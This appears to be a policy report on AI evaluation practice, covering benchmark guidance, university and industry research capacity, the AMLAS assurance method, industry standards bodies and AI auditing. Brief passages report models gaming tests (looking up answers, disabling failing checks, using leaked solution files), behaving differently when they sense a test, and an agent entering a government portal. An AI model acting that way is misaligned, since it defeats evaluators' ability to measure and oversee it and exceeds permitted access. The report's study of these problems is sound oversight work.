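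Evaluators keep so many records because average scores can hide serious faults. A model may refuse to answer because a harmless question looks dangerous, or give the right answer in a format that the marking program rejects. Both count as failures in the average, even though the model may have been able to do the task. A model can also score highly without doing the task. NAAIMES mentions models that search for the answers online, switch off the checks that their code has failed, or find a solution file that someone left in the test environment. Evaluators can cut off internet access and isolate the environment, but they also need to read the records, or scan them with another program whose accuracy they have checked.

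Some models behave differently when something in a question suggests that it is part of a test. Evaluators can report the cases where a model's output mentions being tested. The cue may still affect the model's behaviour when the output does not mention it, and researchers do not yet have a settled way to measure this. This is more serious than a formatting error because it casts doubt on whether results from any test carry over to ordinary use.

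A fault in the service can also lower a score. Providers sometimes compress a model or set it up incorrectly, and the evaluator may not notice. NAAIMES suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy. This is practical, but it makes the developer's figures a reference point for an independent test. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the test until the two agree could lose that independence, so it matters that NAAIMES suggests investigating a discrepancy rather than removing it.

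The numbered stages leave out a useful safeguard, preregistration, although the July document's glossary describes it as best practice for AI evaluations. Preregistration means writing down and approving a study's plan before collecting any data, which makes it harder to change the question to suit the results.

### What the guidance leaves out

The Network chose automated tests and excluded much else. It chose them because they are probably among the first tests a new third-party evaluator will run, and because they can handle large numbers of answers consistently.

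| Left out | What it involves | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of agents | Measuring how AI systems carry out long tasks with software tools | They raise further problems, such as reliability and isolation, which other documents treat in more depth |
| Safeguard tests | Trying to get round a model's protections | None |
| Human uplift studies | Measuring whether people do a task better with AI than with, for example, an internet search | None, but the Network points to guidance from RAND, a research organisation |
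| Expert assessment | Having specialists judge whether a model works at a professional level | None |
| Propensity tests | Measuring how likely a model is to behave in a certain way | None |
| Building new tests | Writing and checking original questions or tasks | None beyond the focus on existing tests |
| Interpreting results | Deciding what a score means | None |

The July guidance excludes the tests that bear most directly on safety, although it is reasonable for a first document to cover one job properly. AISI's attempt to get anthrax instructions out of a chatbot was a safeguard test, and the guidance would have given AISI's experts little help in running one well. A high score on a biology benchmark is only indirect evidence that a model would help an untrained person make a weapon. The Network's members have so far agreed in detail on the type of test that is easiest to standardise.

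Other documents have begun to fill the gaps. NIST AI 200-2, a draft from August, sets out a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). On 24 November NIST opened a draft about uplift for comment until 22 February 2027. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which announced the draft, uses "SI" to mean super intelligence. The AI Security Institute wrote in July that the Network's next guidance would focus particularly on agents.

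### The companion papers

Members also wrote separate papers on the questions left open in February. These carry less weight than the joint guidance because each comes from one institute, but they cover the difficult parts in more depth.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) covers the testing of complete products. A model's weakness can cause different harm once a company builds a product around it. A model that invents facts may get a historical date wrong, while a customer-service chatbot built on it may invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to the payment system may send the wrong refund. The institute therefore wants evaluators to access the product as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, but in an environment isolated from live systems so that a test refund does not pay out real money.

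It also recommends judging both an agent's result and how the agent reached it. If a company requires a fixed sequence of steps, the evaluator should check that the agent followed it. If the agent is free to choose a route, that check would penalise a correct solution, so it makes more sense to check whether the right file changed in the right way.

No universal pass mark exists for such products. The Singapore institute suggests comparing a product with its previous version, with people or with similar products, and identifying some failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score. If testers find one of these, the company must fix it and test again. The suggestion doesn't settle how much testing is enough when they find none. After 300 independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a chatbot that handles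 10,000 similar conversations a month would fail in about 100 of them.

According to the Canadian paper, evaluators should publish as much as they safely can, including the purpose, the method, the exact version and settings of the model, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest. They should withhold questions about making weapons, techniques for defeating safeguards, and enough of the test set to limit contamination. The paper distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need every detail of a weakness to repair it. Readers outside the trusted group have to accept part of the result without being able to check it, which makes disclosing conflicts of interest more important.

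The French institute, INESIA, advises evaluators who are short of time, money or access to ask first what decision the test will inform and which results would change it, according to the AI Security Institute's summary of its paper. They should then start with a light test and look more closely only if it finds something. This saves money when the likely problem is large. But a light test is a poor way to rule out a rare failure, as the 300 tests show, so an evaluator who stops after a clean result should state what size of problem the test could have missed. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes research by EU staff on how evaluations can give useful information about risk without an excessive burden, and the July document refers evaluators with few resources to that research.

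The papers are broadly compatible, but their aims sometimes conflict. Singapore's realistic tests fit one product so closely that, as the institute admits, their results are hard to compare with another product's, yet comparability is one of the main aims of the joint guidance. Canada's preference for openness may conflict with the confidentiality that a bank or hospital demands before it lets an evaluator in. Evaluators have to settle these conflicts case by case, and the French advice to start from the decision is probably the most useful guide. A buyer choosing between two models needs comparable scores, whereas a hospital about to switch on a particular chatbot needs a realistic test of that chatbot.

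### Agreement and evidence

Companies had influence from the start. The American draft grew out of work with them, and they were present in San Diego and again in Seoul. They have more experience testing frontier models than almost anyone, so a hub that ignored them would write worse guidance. They also have an interest in how outsiders test their products.

Everyone else had their best opportunity to advise NIST on AI 800-2 during the 60-day comment period. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights and civil society organisations praised the effort to make evaluations valid and reproducible, and asked NIST to strengthen and expand it. Researchers at Princeton University sent findings on the reliability of AI agents in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Both letters are public because the senders published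 them. NIST has said it may release the comments on its August draft, which would let outsiders see whose advice it took.

Neither the July document nor its announcement mentions a public comment period. Civil society organisations attended the meeting in Seoul, but the Network had already completed the text by then. The American institute has also openly stated its political aims in the Network, including promoting American interests and countering authoritarian influence. These aims do not change the formula for a margin of error, but they could affect which subjects the Network takes up next.

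The evidence is stronger for some of these practices than for others. Keeping the final questions apart from the tuning questions follows from basic statistics. The advice on cheating comes from faults that evaluators have seen in real tests. The 70–80% share for tuning is a convention, according to the footnote. The July document does not grade the evidence for each practice. NIST was more candid when it asked readers of AI 800-2 which practices were established and which were only emerging.

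A direct test of the guidance would give the same model to several teams and ask only some of them to follow the document. It would then compare how closely the results agreed within each group and how well they predicted the model's performance in ordinary use. The Network cites no such trial. It has shown that specialists from ten governments' institutes can agree on these steps, and they give a good reason for most of them.

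## What can universities do that companies cannot, and the reverse?

A trial of the Network's guidance would need researchers, as every new practice does. A hub can employ some itself, but most people with the right skills work for universities or AI companies. Universities have run safety centres for software security and offshore drilling, so they are a natural choice to do the same for AI. They have less computing power and less money for staff than the companies, and they see less of how people use the products. But they are freer to publish and can work on one problem for longer.

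### Computing power and staff

Until 2014 universities produced more of each year's notable machine learning models than companies did, according to *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), a Stanford University policy brief by Klyman, Bao and colleagues. In 2025 companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models counted in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, while joint projects produced five and universities one. The research group Epoch AI selects the models by hand, so the list is not a complete count, but the trend is probably too large for the selection method to explain.

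The main reason is the cost of computing. In 2024 Princeton announced that it would buy 300 H100s, then the best AI chips on sale, in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000. Klyman and colleagues add that academics typically had access to between one and eight such chips. Buying chips once does not help for long. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, if a university kept the same chips for four years, its share of the total would fall by about 99%.

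A university team can put 1,500 questions to a commercial model for a modest fee, because the company has already paid to train it. Testing whether a training method makes models less honest costs much more, because the team has to train several models and compare them. The team can use small models, but the results may not hold for the largest ones.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and modify the models. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. University researchers can therefore develop many methods on models they can afford, but someone still has to test those methods on the strongest models before recommending them to frontier developers.

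Companies also pay much more. In the figures that Klyman and colleagues collected, the average American computer science professor earned $113,000 a year, and an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta earned $335,000 in total compensation. In 2011 new AI PhDs were equally likely to join a university or a company, but by 2020 nearly 70% went to companies. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, *Science*, 2023) describes the same shift.

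Industry's share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada has fallen from its peak of 77% in 2022, as Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026) notes. In 2024, industry took 62.75% and academia took 31.59%, according to Stanford HAI. Stanford HAI writes in its education chapter summary that industry's "share" stayed flat, but these figures suggest that the number did. For every 100 new PhDs in 2022 there were 122 in 2024, and 62.75% of 122 is about 77, the same number as in 2022. Universities therefore took on the additional graduates without companies hiring fewer. The count covers all of AI, so it does not show how many of the new academics work on safety.

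### Access to systems in use, and freedom to publish

Companies can see how people use their AI products, and more money would not give universities the same access. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists data that only the companies have: logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust a model's behaviour, and the results of internal tests. Outside researchers mostly have to work with incidents that reach the press, old or heavily summarised collections of chats, and their own tests of public models.

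Suppose a hospital wants to know whether nurses stop checking a chatbot's answers after using it for a month, which no benchmark can measure. The company that makes the chatbot could look for signs of this in its logs, while a university would need permission from the hospital and perhaps the company. Some government institutes can test models before release by agreement with the developers, but university researchers usually have to wait until release.

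Outside researchers also learn less about how companies built the models. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with open-source code. Without the code, outside researchers cannot repeat the training to check a company's claims about it.

Universities have an advantage over companies in publishing. Academics build careers on published work, including work that embarrasses a company, whereas a company's researchers may have to consider lawsuits and rivals. Strauss and colleagues found signs that the number of public papers on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) fell between 2023 and 2024. It fell particularly steeply at Google DeepMind, and they cite a report that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley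 and the University of Washington, so company secrecy cannot fully explain the decline.

Academics can lose the freedom to publish their findings when they depend on a company for access. According to Strauss and colleagues, academic partnerships typically give researchers very limited access and require the company's approval before publication. A professor who accepts those terms has better data than colleagues outside the partnership but may be unable to report the most important findings.

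Klyman and colleagues argue that universities can also take a longer view, because their research is not tied to product cycles. This suits work on the general methods that companies have the least reason to pay for. Grants run out and doctoral students need results within a few years, but that is still much longer than the few months in which the industry replaces its models.

### What each side has studied

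If universities used these freedoms fully, they would study the problems that companies prefer to avoid. Strauss and colleagues tried to find out whether universities do this. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). The papers came from OpenAlex, a public database of research, and from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI.

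They then picked out the safety research in two stages. First they kept papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias" or "testing", which roughly halved the collection. Next they used an OpenAI model to check whether each remaining paper was actually about safety or reliability, which left 1,178. They also used the model to sort each paper into one of eight categories, such as alignment (making a model behave as people intend), ethics and bias, or privacy and security. For most counts, they divided the credit for a paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

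Companies concentrated their research on alignment and testing, mostly on models before release. Universities were much more prominent in ethics and bias. The companies published fewer papers on generative AI overall, but other researchers cited their papers an average of 78 times each, compared with 22 for university papers.

Strauss and colleagues also ran a separate keyword search of all the papers, not only those on safety, for areas where they thought deployed systems posed high risks. The counts below give credit by authorship, and the last column divides the academic count by the corporate one.

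| Area | Academic papers | Corporate papers | Academic per corporate paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising, hiring and other commercial uses | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Flattery, persuasion and other effects on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
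| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Across generative AI, the universities published about 2.3 papers for each corporate one. Relative to that ratio, the universities gave more attention to misinformation and medicine, and the companies gave more to accuracy. This roughly fits the companies' commercial incentives, since customers notice invented facts, while the victims of misinformation are often not their customers. The numbers are small, though, so a few more papers in any row could change its ratio a lot.

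The universities hardly filled the gap, since these areas together made up 6% of their papers, against 4% for the companies. Only 26% of the papers on medicine counted as safety or reliability research. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Only four papers in the whole collection covered moderation and filtering, which are among the main protections in actual products. Universities also gave a smaller share of their work to safety and reliability than companies did, 12% against 16%.

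Academics neglect many of the same subjects as companies. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. But academics may simply avoid questions about deployed systems because they cannot get the data, and the paper's counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The study has other weaknesses. It counts only published work, so a company that investigates addiction and keeps the results private looks the same as one that ignores the subject. An AI model did much of the sorting from titles and abstracts alone, and the paper is inconsistent about which model. The keywords were narrow, so the search for medical papers, which relied on words such as "hospital" and "clinician", could miss a paper that mentioned only patients. The text gives 57 academic papers on medicine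 but the table gives 53, and the academic and corporate papers in another table add up to 8,261 instead of 9,439.

The study's citation counts understate the companies' influence because they leave out an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. The OpenAI work they do include has 17,709 in total. The collection ends in March 2025, so the finding that there was almost no company research on the safety of AI agents may be out of date. The study is decent evidence that public research on deployed systems was scarce, but weaker evidence about who was to blame.

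Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give outsiders different levels of access to data from high-risk applications. Approved academics would get limited samples with protections for users' privacy, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies already collect these records to monitor their products, so sharing them may take little extra technical work. The legal risk is harder to estimate, because the records could help someone sue. The proposal therefore includes legal protection for companies that share data and researchers who study it, which a hub could not grant by itself.

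### A method from the University of York

Universities can also turn research into a practice engineers can follow. In 2016 a review for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity, concluded that assurance and regulation were the biggest obstacles to benefiting from robots and autonomous systems. Assurance means giving people justified confidence that a system is safe. According to the University of York's *Safe, assured and regulated robotics and autonomous systems*, the charity became the main outside funder of a £12 million programme at York, to which the university also contributed. The programme paid for research, trials with industry, training and free guidance.

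Its best-known product is probably *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), which Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021. It helps developers build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. AMLAS covers the part of the system that learns from data. The table applies its six steps to a hypothetical warehouse robot that uses a camera to avoid people.

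| Step | What the developers do | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Describe the component's job, its surroundings and its safety role in the whole system | The camera software must find people early enough for the robot to stop |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn that role into measurable targets | Find anyone within three metres, in any lighting the warehouse uses |
| 3. Data | Decide what the data must contain, then collect and check it | Include people who are crouching or half hidden by shelves |
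| 4. Learning | Train the model, record the design choices and test it internally | Compare several models against the targets |
| 5. Verification | Check the model with data that its developers have not used | A separate team tests it on new images |
| 6. Deployment | Fit the model into the system, test the whole and prepare for errors | Slow the robot down when the lens is dirty |

At each step, the developers write part of the argument and attach the evidence for it. If verification fails, they return to an earlier step, perhaps to collect different data. The Network's guidance also holds back some questions until the final test, but AMLAS goes further by having people who did not build the model run that test.

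The second step is harder than it looks. Suppose the robot can examine five images before it has to brake, and the model detects a person in 90% of the images that contain one. If its mistakes were independent, it would miss the person in all five images only once in 100,000 encounters. But the five images are nearly identical, so a dark coat that hides someone in the first will probably hide them in the rest. At worst, the robot misses the person in one encounter in ten. The developers therefore need to set a target for whole encounters as well as single images, and to include people in dark coats in their data.

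AMLAS works best for a component with a defined job in a known setting. A general-purpose chatbot has neither, so its developer would struggle to complete even the first step. A hospital that uses the chatbot only to sort appointment requests could get much further.

Borg and colleagues (2022), who work outside York, used AMLAS in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* to build a safety case for software that detects pedestrians and triggers a car's emergency brake. They tested the software in a simulator. Their work shows that others can apply the method to a realistic component, but it does not show how many companies use AMLAS for products on sale, or whether those products have fewer accidents.

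The best evidence of wider influence comes from Nicholas Hall, an inspector at the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. He joined a project in York's programme on robots that work alongside people. He attended weekly meetings, suggested ways to make the safety evidence more useful to a regulator and ran a workshop for 20 people from his agency, industry and universities. In the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Nick Hall HSE case study*, he says that he would "probably have arrived at a similar position" without the programme, but that it sped up his thinking. He expects the experience to have some effect on his work on international standards for industrial robots. According to the case study, it is also expected to have some effect on his agency's policy.

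York published this testimony about its own programme, and Hall was a partner in the project, so both had reasons to describe it favourably, which makes his admission more believable. By his account, the programme saved an unknown amount of time but did not change the conclusion. Saving time can still be valuable. In the earlier example, where six companies each gain 1 a year from a practice, adopting it a year sooner is worth 6.

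The charity has since joined York in a £10 million successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy. One of the centre's three research priorities is assurance after deployment, an area in which Strauss and colleagues found little work. According to the University of York's *£10 million pound Centre dedicated to safety assurance of AI and autonomy*, two philanthropists gave £2 million for scholarships, and a publicly funded doctoral centre planned to start with 12 students. York calls the centre "neutral, independent, and trusted". Its funding partly supports that claim, since none of the named backers is an AI developer.

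### Money, speed and focus

Many academics take money from the companies they study. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Abdalla and Abdalla traced the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Among those whose funding they could identify, more than half had received money from large technology companies. This does not prove that the money changed anyone's findings. It more likely affects which subjects researchers choose, because someone who hopes for another grant may avoid questions the sponsor would dislike.

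Companies can also give support in kind. Britain's new £165 million biosecurity initiative will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK. That could be worth more than the public money, although the services cost the companies much less than £200 million to provide. Universities can reduce the risk of company influence by disclosing their funding and keeping the right to publish their results, but neither measure helps much if a company can decline to renew its support.

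University research can also be slow to appear. Five years passed between the charity's 2016 review and AMLAS, and ChatGPT came out the following year. AMLAS is still useful for warehouse robots, but a university that had spent those five years studying the weaknesses of one language model would have produced little of use. Academics can avoid the wait for publication by posting drafts before journals review them, as most AI researchers do, but the research itself still takes time.

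When staff leave for industry, the university loses their expertise, but safety does not always suffer. Someone who learned to write safety cases at York may keep writing them at a company where nobody would have read the guidance. The loss is worse when a hub depends on a few senior people, because they take their knowledge of unfinished projects with them.

Universities can also struggle to concentrate on one job. More than a dozen of them back the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) reported that an independent panel found clear value in the institute's work but thought its governance was holding it back. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, agreed that year to give the institute £100 million over five years, according to Research Live's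 *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*. In September 2025 the minister Lord Vallance told Parliament that the institute still had to move from a broad portfolio of projects to a more focused model, as Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) records.

In April 2026 another UKRI review, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, reported clear evidence of scientific excellence but concluded that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The panel wanted a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. It also asked for clearer priorities, the return of outside scientific scrutiny, and an agreed way to measure value for money. By the end of November the institute was making "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making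 progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

The Turing's troubles show that good scientists and £100 million are not enough for an institute to succeed, but they do not show that universities are bad at safety research, because the Turing was never mainly a safety hub. An institute with many university partners has a reason to give each of them a project, which may produce a collection of good papers that no company or regulator asked for. York avoided this by working on one question, how to show that an autonomous system is safe. The Turing's new mission should give it a similar focus, but defence work is often secret, and an institute that cannot publish loses one of the main advantages of using academics.

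### What public money can buy

Governments can replace some industry funding, but they cannot match industry's spending. Klyman and colleagues compare more than $340 billion of AI investment by industry in 2021 with $1.5 billion for academic AI research from American government agencies. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the industry figure is global and includes everything companies spend on building and selling products, whereas a safety practice may need only a small team.

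Grants for safety research are much smaller. In July 2025 AISI and its partners launched the Alignment Project with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the partners, so some of the money came from within the industry. Larger schemes for AI may do little for safety. When UKRI (2026) announced funding for 20 new AI fellows, it gave personalised medicine, clean energy and nuclear safety as examples of what they would work on. Using AI to improve nuclear safety is a different task from making AI itself safe.

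Quantum technology provides a better-measured example of public grants to university hubs. UKRI's engineering council invested about £300 million in research hubs and training at more than 30 universities between 2014 and 2024. News Anyway's *UKRI evaluation finds £300 million quantum investment created 74 spinouts* (2026) reports that independent evaluators put the benefits at £547 million and the programme's costs at £442 million, or about £1.24 for every pound spent. Some of those benefits are forecasts for 2030–31. The evaluators also found that many researchers would probably have gone abroad without the programme, which is encouraging for a field where people worry about losing staff. But the programme's main results were jobs, new companies and private investment, and nobody can count the accidents a safety hub prevents in the same way.

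Shared public computers ease universities' shortage of chips. The Swiss national supercomputing centre offers academics more than 10,000 H100s, according to Klyman and colleagues. That is 33 times as many as Princeton bought, but less than 3% of Meta's order. It would be enough for many experiments on medium-sized models if safety researchers could get a reasonable share of the time, but they have to compete for it with other scientists and sometimes with companies. In Britain, for example, UKRI gives selected AI start-ups free use of public supercomputers, as ITPro's *UK government urged to take stakes in publicly-funded tech firms* notes.

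A professor with three doctoral students and no engineers can make only limited use of computing time. Klyman and colleagues therefore recommend "team science", in which universities build large groups from several disciplines, as physicists do at the particle laboratory CERN. Universities would have to change how they award credit and permanent jobs, because they usually reward individual discoveries. A safety practice needs people to write software, check data and maintain the guidance after the first paper appears, but academics may get little credit for this work.

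Secondments could deal with the lack of access more cheaply. An academic who spends six months at an AI company can see its logs and learn which precautions its engineers find practical, and a company engineer who spends six months at a university can help turn an internal habit into a method others can use. Hall's weekly meetings with the York programme were a part-time version of this, with a regulator in place of a company. The terms of the exchange matter more than its length. A company that can veto publication gains a skilled temporary employee, possibly with no benefit to the public. A hub that pays for a secondment should therefore secure, before the work begins, the right to publish the method, even if the users' data has to stay private.

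## How far can industry bodies, auditors and insurers do the job?

Companies could also agree on safety practices among themselves, or pay others to check them, which would leave a public hub with little to do. There are good arguments for this. A frontier developer sees a new model before anyone else and knows which precautions its engineers find workable. It also loses money when a bad rule delays a product, whereas an official who recommends a useless test bears almost none of the cost.

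Companies can also act sooner than public bodies. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest, describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an automated kill switch failed and an AI model kept running for more than two hours, until engineers stopped it by hand. No public body could have stepped in that quickly. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both pointed to their own recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short on safety. Standards bodies work much more slowly, reviewing a formal international standard only every few years, according to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares such standards with five companies' own safety frameworks.

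But a company with the knowledge may not share it promptly. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June 2026, and the prime minister made this public on 23 September. His government later called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. The companies themselves do not claim that voluntary action is enough. Both leaders mentioned their pauses while asking for tighter rules, and *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's case for mandatory national requirements. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) quotes Lehane as saying that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

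### Industry bodies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders promised to use their expertise to improve tests and to build a public library of solutions to support best practices. The Forum also has a fund for independent safety research. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members share safety information with one another. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that very few details of how this works are public.

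Private sharing lets members warn one another quickly without helping attackers. If one member discovers a prompt that defeats its chatbot's safeguards and suspects that the same prompt works on other chatbots, it can warn the other members that day without publishing the prompt. Each member gains from the warnings it receives, so the arrangement may last without penalties. But outsiders cannot tell how often members warn one another, and a member that withholds a warning breaks no publicly known rule.

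Competition law makes some cooperation between rivals risky. Regulators have often accepted that joint research can benefit customers, so companies that compare test methods are probably fairly safe. An agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold is harder to defend, because the companies are agreeing to supply less. Felstead discusses agreements to limit supply along with price fixing, dividing up markets and exchanging commercially sensitive information. He argues that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter useful cooperation, even if the companies would win. Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 to explain what the law allows, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, requested a narrow exemption in September 2026.

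Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate. His suspicion is reasonable when rivals want to agree on release dates, but less so when they want a common form for reporting incidents. A hub could reduce the legal risk by collecting the reports and publishing only the lessons, so rivals would have less need to exchange confidential details.

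### A standards body run by three developers

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that in July he called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. He wanted industry to provide most of the money because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and computing power.

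The details are less certain, because they come from unnamed people. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to open the body by early 2027, without government oversight. It does not appear to have opened by the end of November 2026. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the tentative name and reports that the body is planned to set standards for tests before release and for reporting incidents, and to certify outside auditors. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of The Information's report, adds that the planners had not decided whether the body would test models itself or how it would divide the work with the American government's institute, then still called CAISI. Some of them thought the institute might have too few resources for the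 testing that frontier models need.

The three companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private organisation that American brokerage firms pay for. It writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. Expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires most firms that trade for the public to belong. FINRA also answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Fortune (2026), no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulating bodies and oversee them.

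The AI companies had at first wanted federal oversight too, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order won too little support inside the Trump administration. The body now planned would be funded like FINRA but would lack its legal power. A developer that failed a test could resign from the body and release the model anyway. Expulsion would then be a threat only if customers cared about membership, for example if hospitals refused to buy from non-members.

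The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian competitor, accused the largest American AI developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere has a commercial reason to object, but the concern is sensible. Tests costing $5 million a year would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 5% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The planned body would also decide which models need testing. According to the Chinese account, the planners did not expect the first round to cover Meta or many developers of open models, although the standards could apply to their models later.

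Cohere's boss said he wanted guardrails and objected only to who would write them. His company's later behaviour is consistent with that. In November 2026 it joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and six other companies in signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with the governments of Canada, France and four other countries. The signatories promised to develop common technical standards and allow some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta had not signed and that nobody knew how the promises would be enforced. One signature is weak evidence, but it suggests that some companies that would reject standards from their rivals will accept them from a group that includes governments.

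### Auditors paid by the companies they check

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say that outsiders should examine frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Rivals could test one another's models, as Elon Musk proposed in September 2026 and as OpenAI and Anthropic tried in a 2025 pilot. A rival has the skill to do this, but it might learn trade secrets, and two companies that expect to test each other again may both be lenient. Professional auditors avoid some of these problems because they do not sell competing models.

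*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan. Private auditors would check developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to confidential information. They would examine the whole company, not only its models, because harm can also come from a stolen model, a system used only internally, or a bad management decision. Today, developers often set the terms of outside testing in individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can influence what the testers examine and publish.

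Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can comment mainly on one system. At the highest level, they could rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the researchers recommend level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. Because a model can change within days of an audit, auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

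Auditors face a conflict of interest if the audited company chooses and pays them. Suppose an auditor hopes to earn $10 million from a developer over five years. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, its expected cost to the auditor is $4 million. If the auditor softens the report, it has a 10% chance of being caught and losing $20 million in penalties and other business, an expected cost of only $2 million. This incentive can matter even if the auditor isn't corrupt, because many findings are matters of judgement. The pressure is worse in AI because there are so few frontier developers that an auditor may be unable to replace a lost client.

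If someone other than the developer picks and pays the auditor, the $4 million cost of honesty largely disappears. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on such payment models. They also want standard contract terms, so developers cannot shop around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. These measures lower the cost of honesty but do not remove it. Having an inspector recheck audits instead raises the expected cost of softening a report. If rechecking raises the chance of discovery from 10% to 25%, softening the report costs $5 million on average, which is more than honesty costs. Disclosing financial ties, another of the proposals, helps only if readers then trust the report less or choose a different auditor.

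To recheck auditors' work, Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, to inspect the firms that audit American public companies. The AI version would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. The plan's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test or certify products and could gain work if audits became common. They therefore have a reason to exaggerate the need for audits, but not to propose a body that could withdraw their accreditation.

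### Audit laws and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of frontier developers' compliance from 2028, while bills for mandatory audits in the US Congress have not become law, according to Tam, in *United States*. California's current law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as moving towards a common baseline. That description fits the rules on publication and reporting better than those on auditing, where Illinois has gone further.

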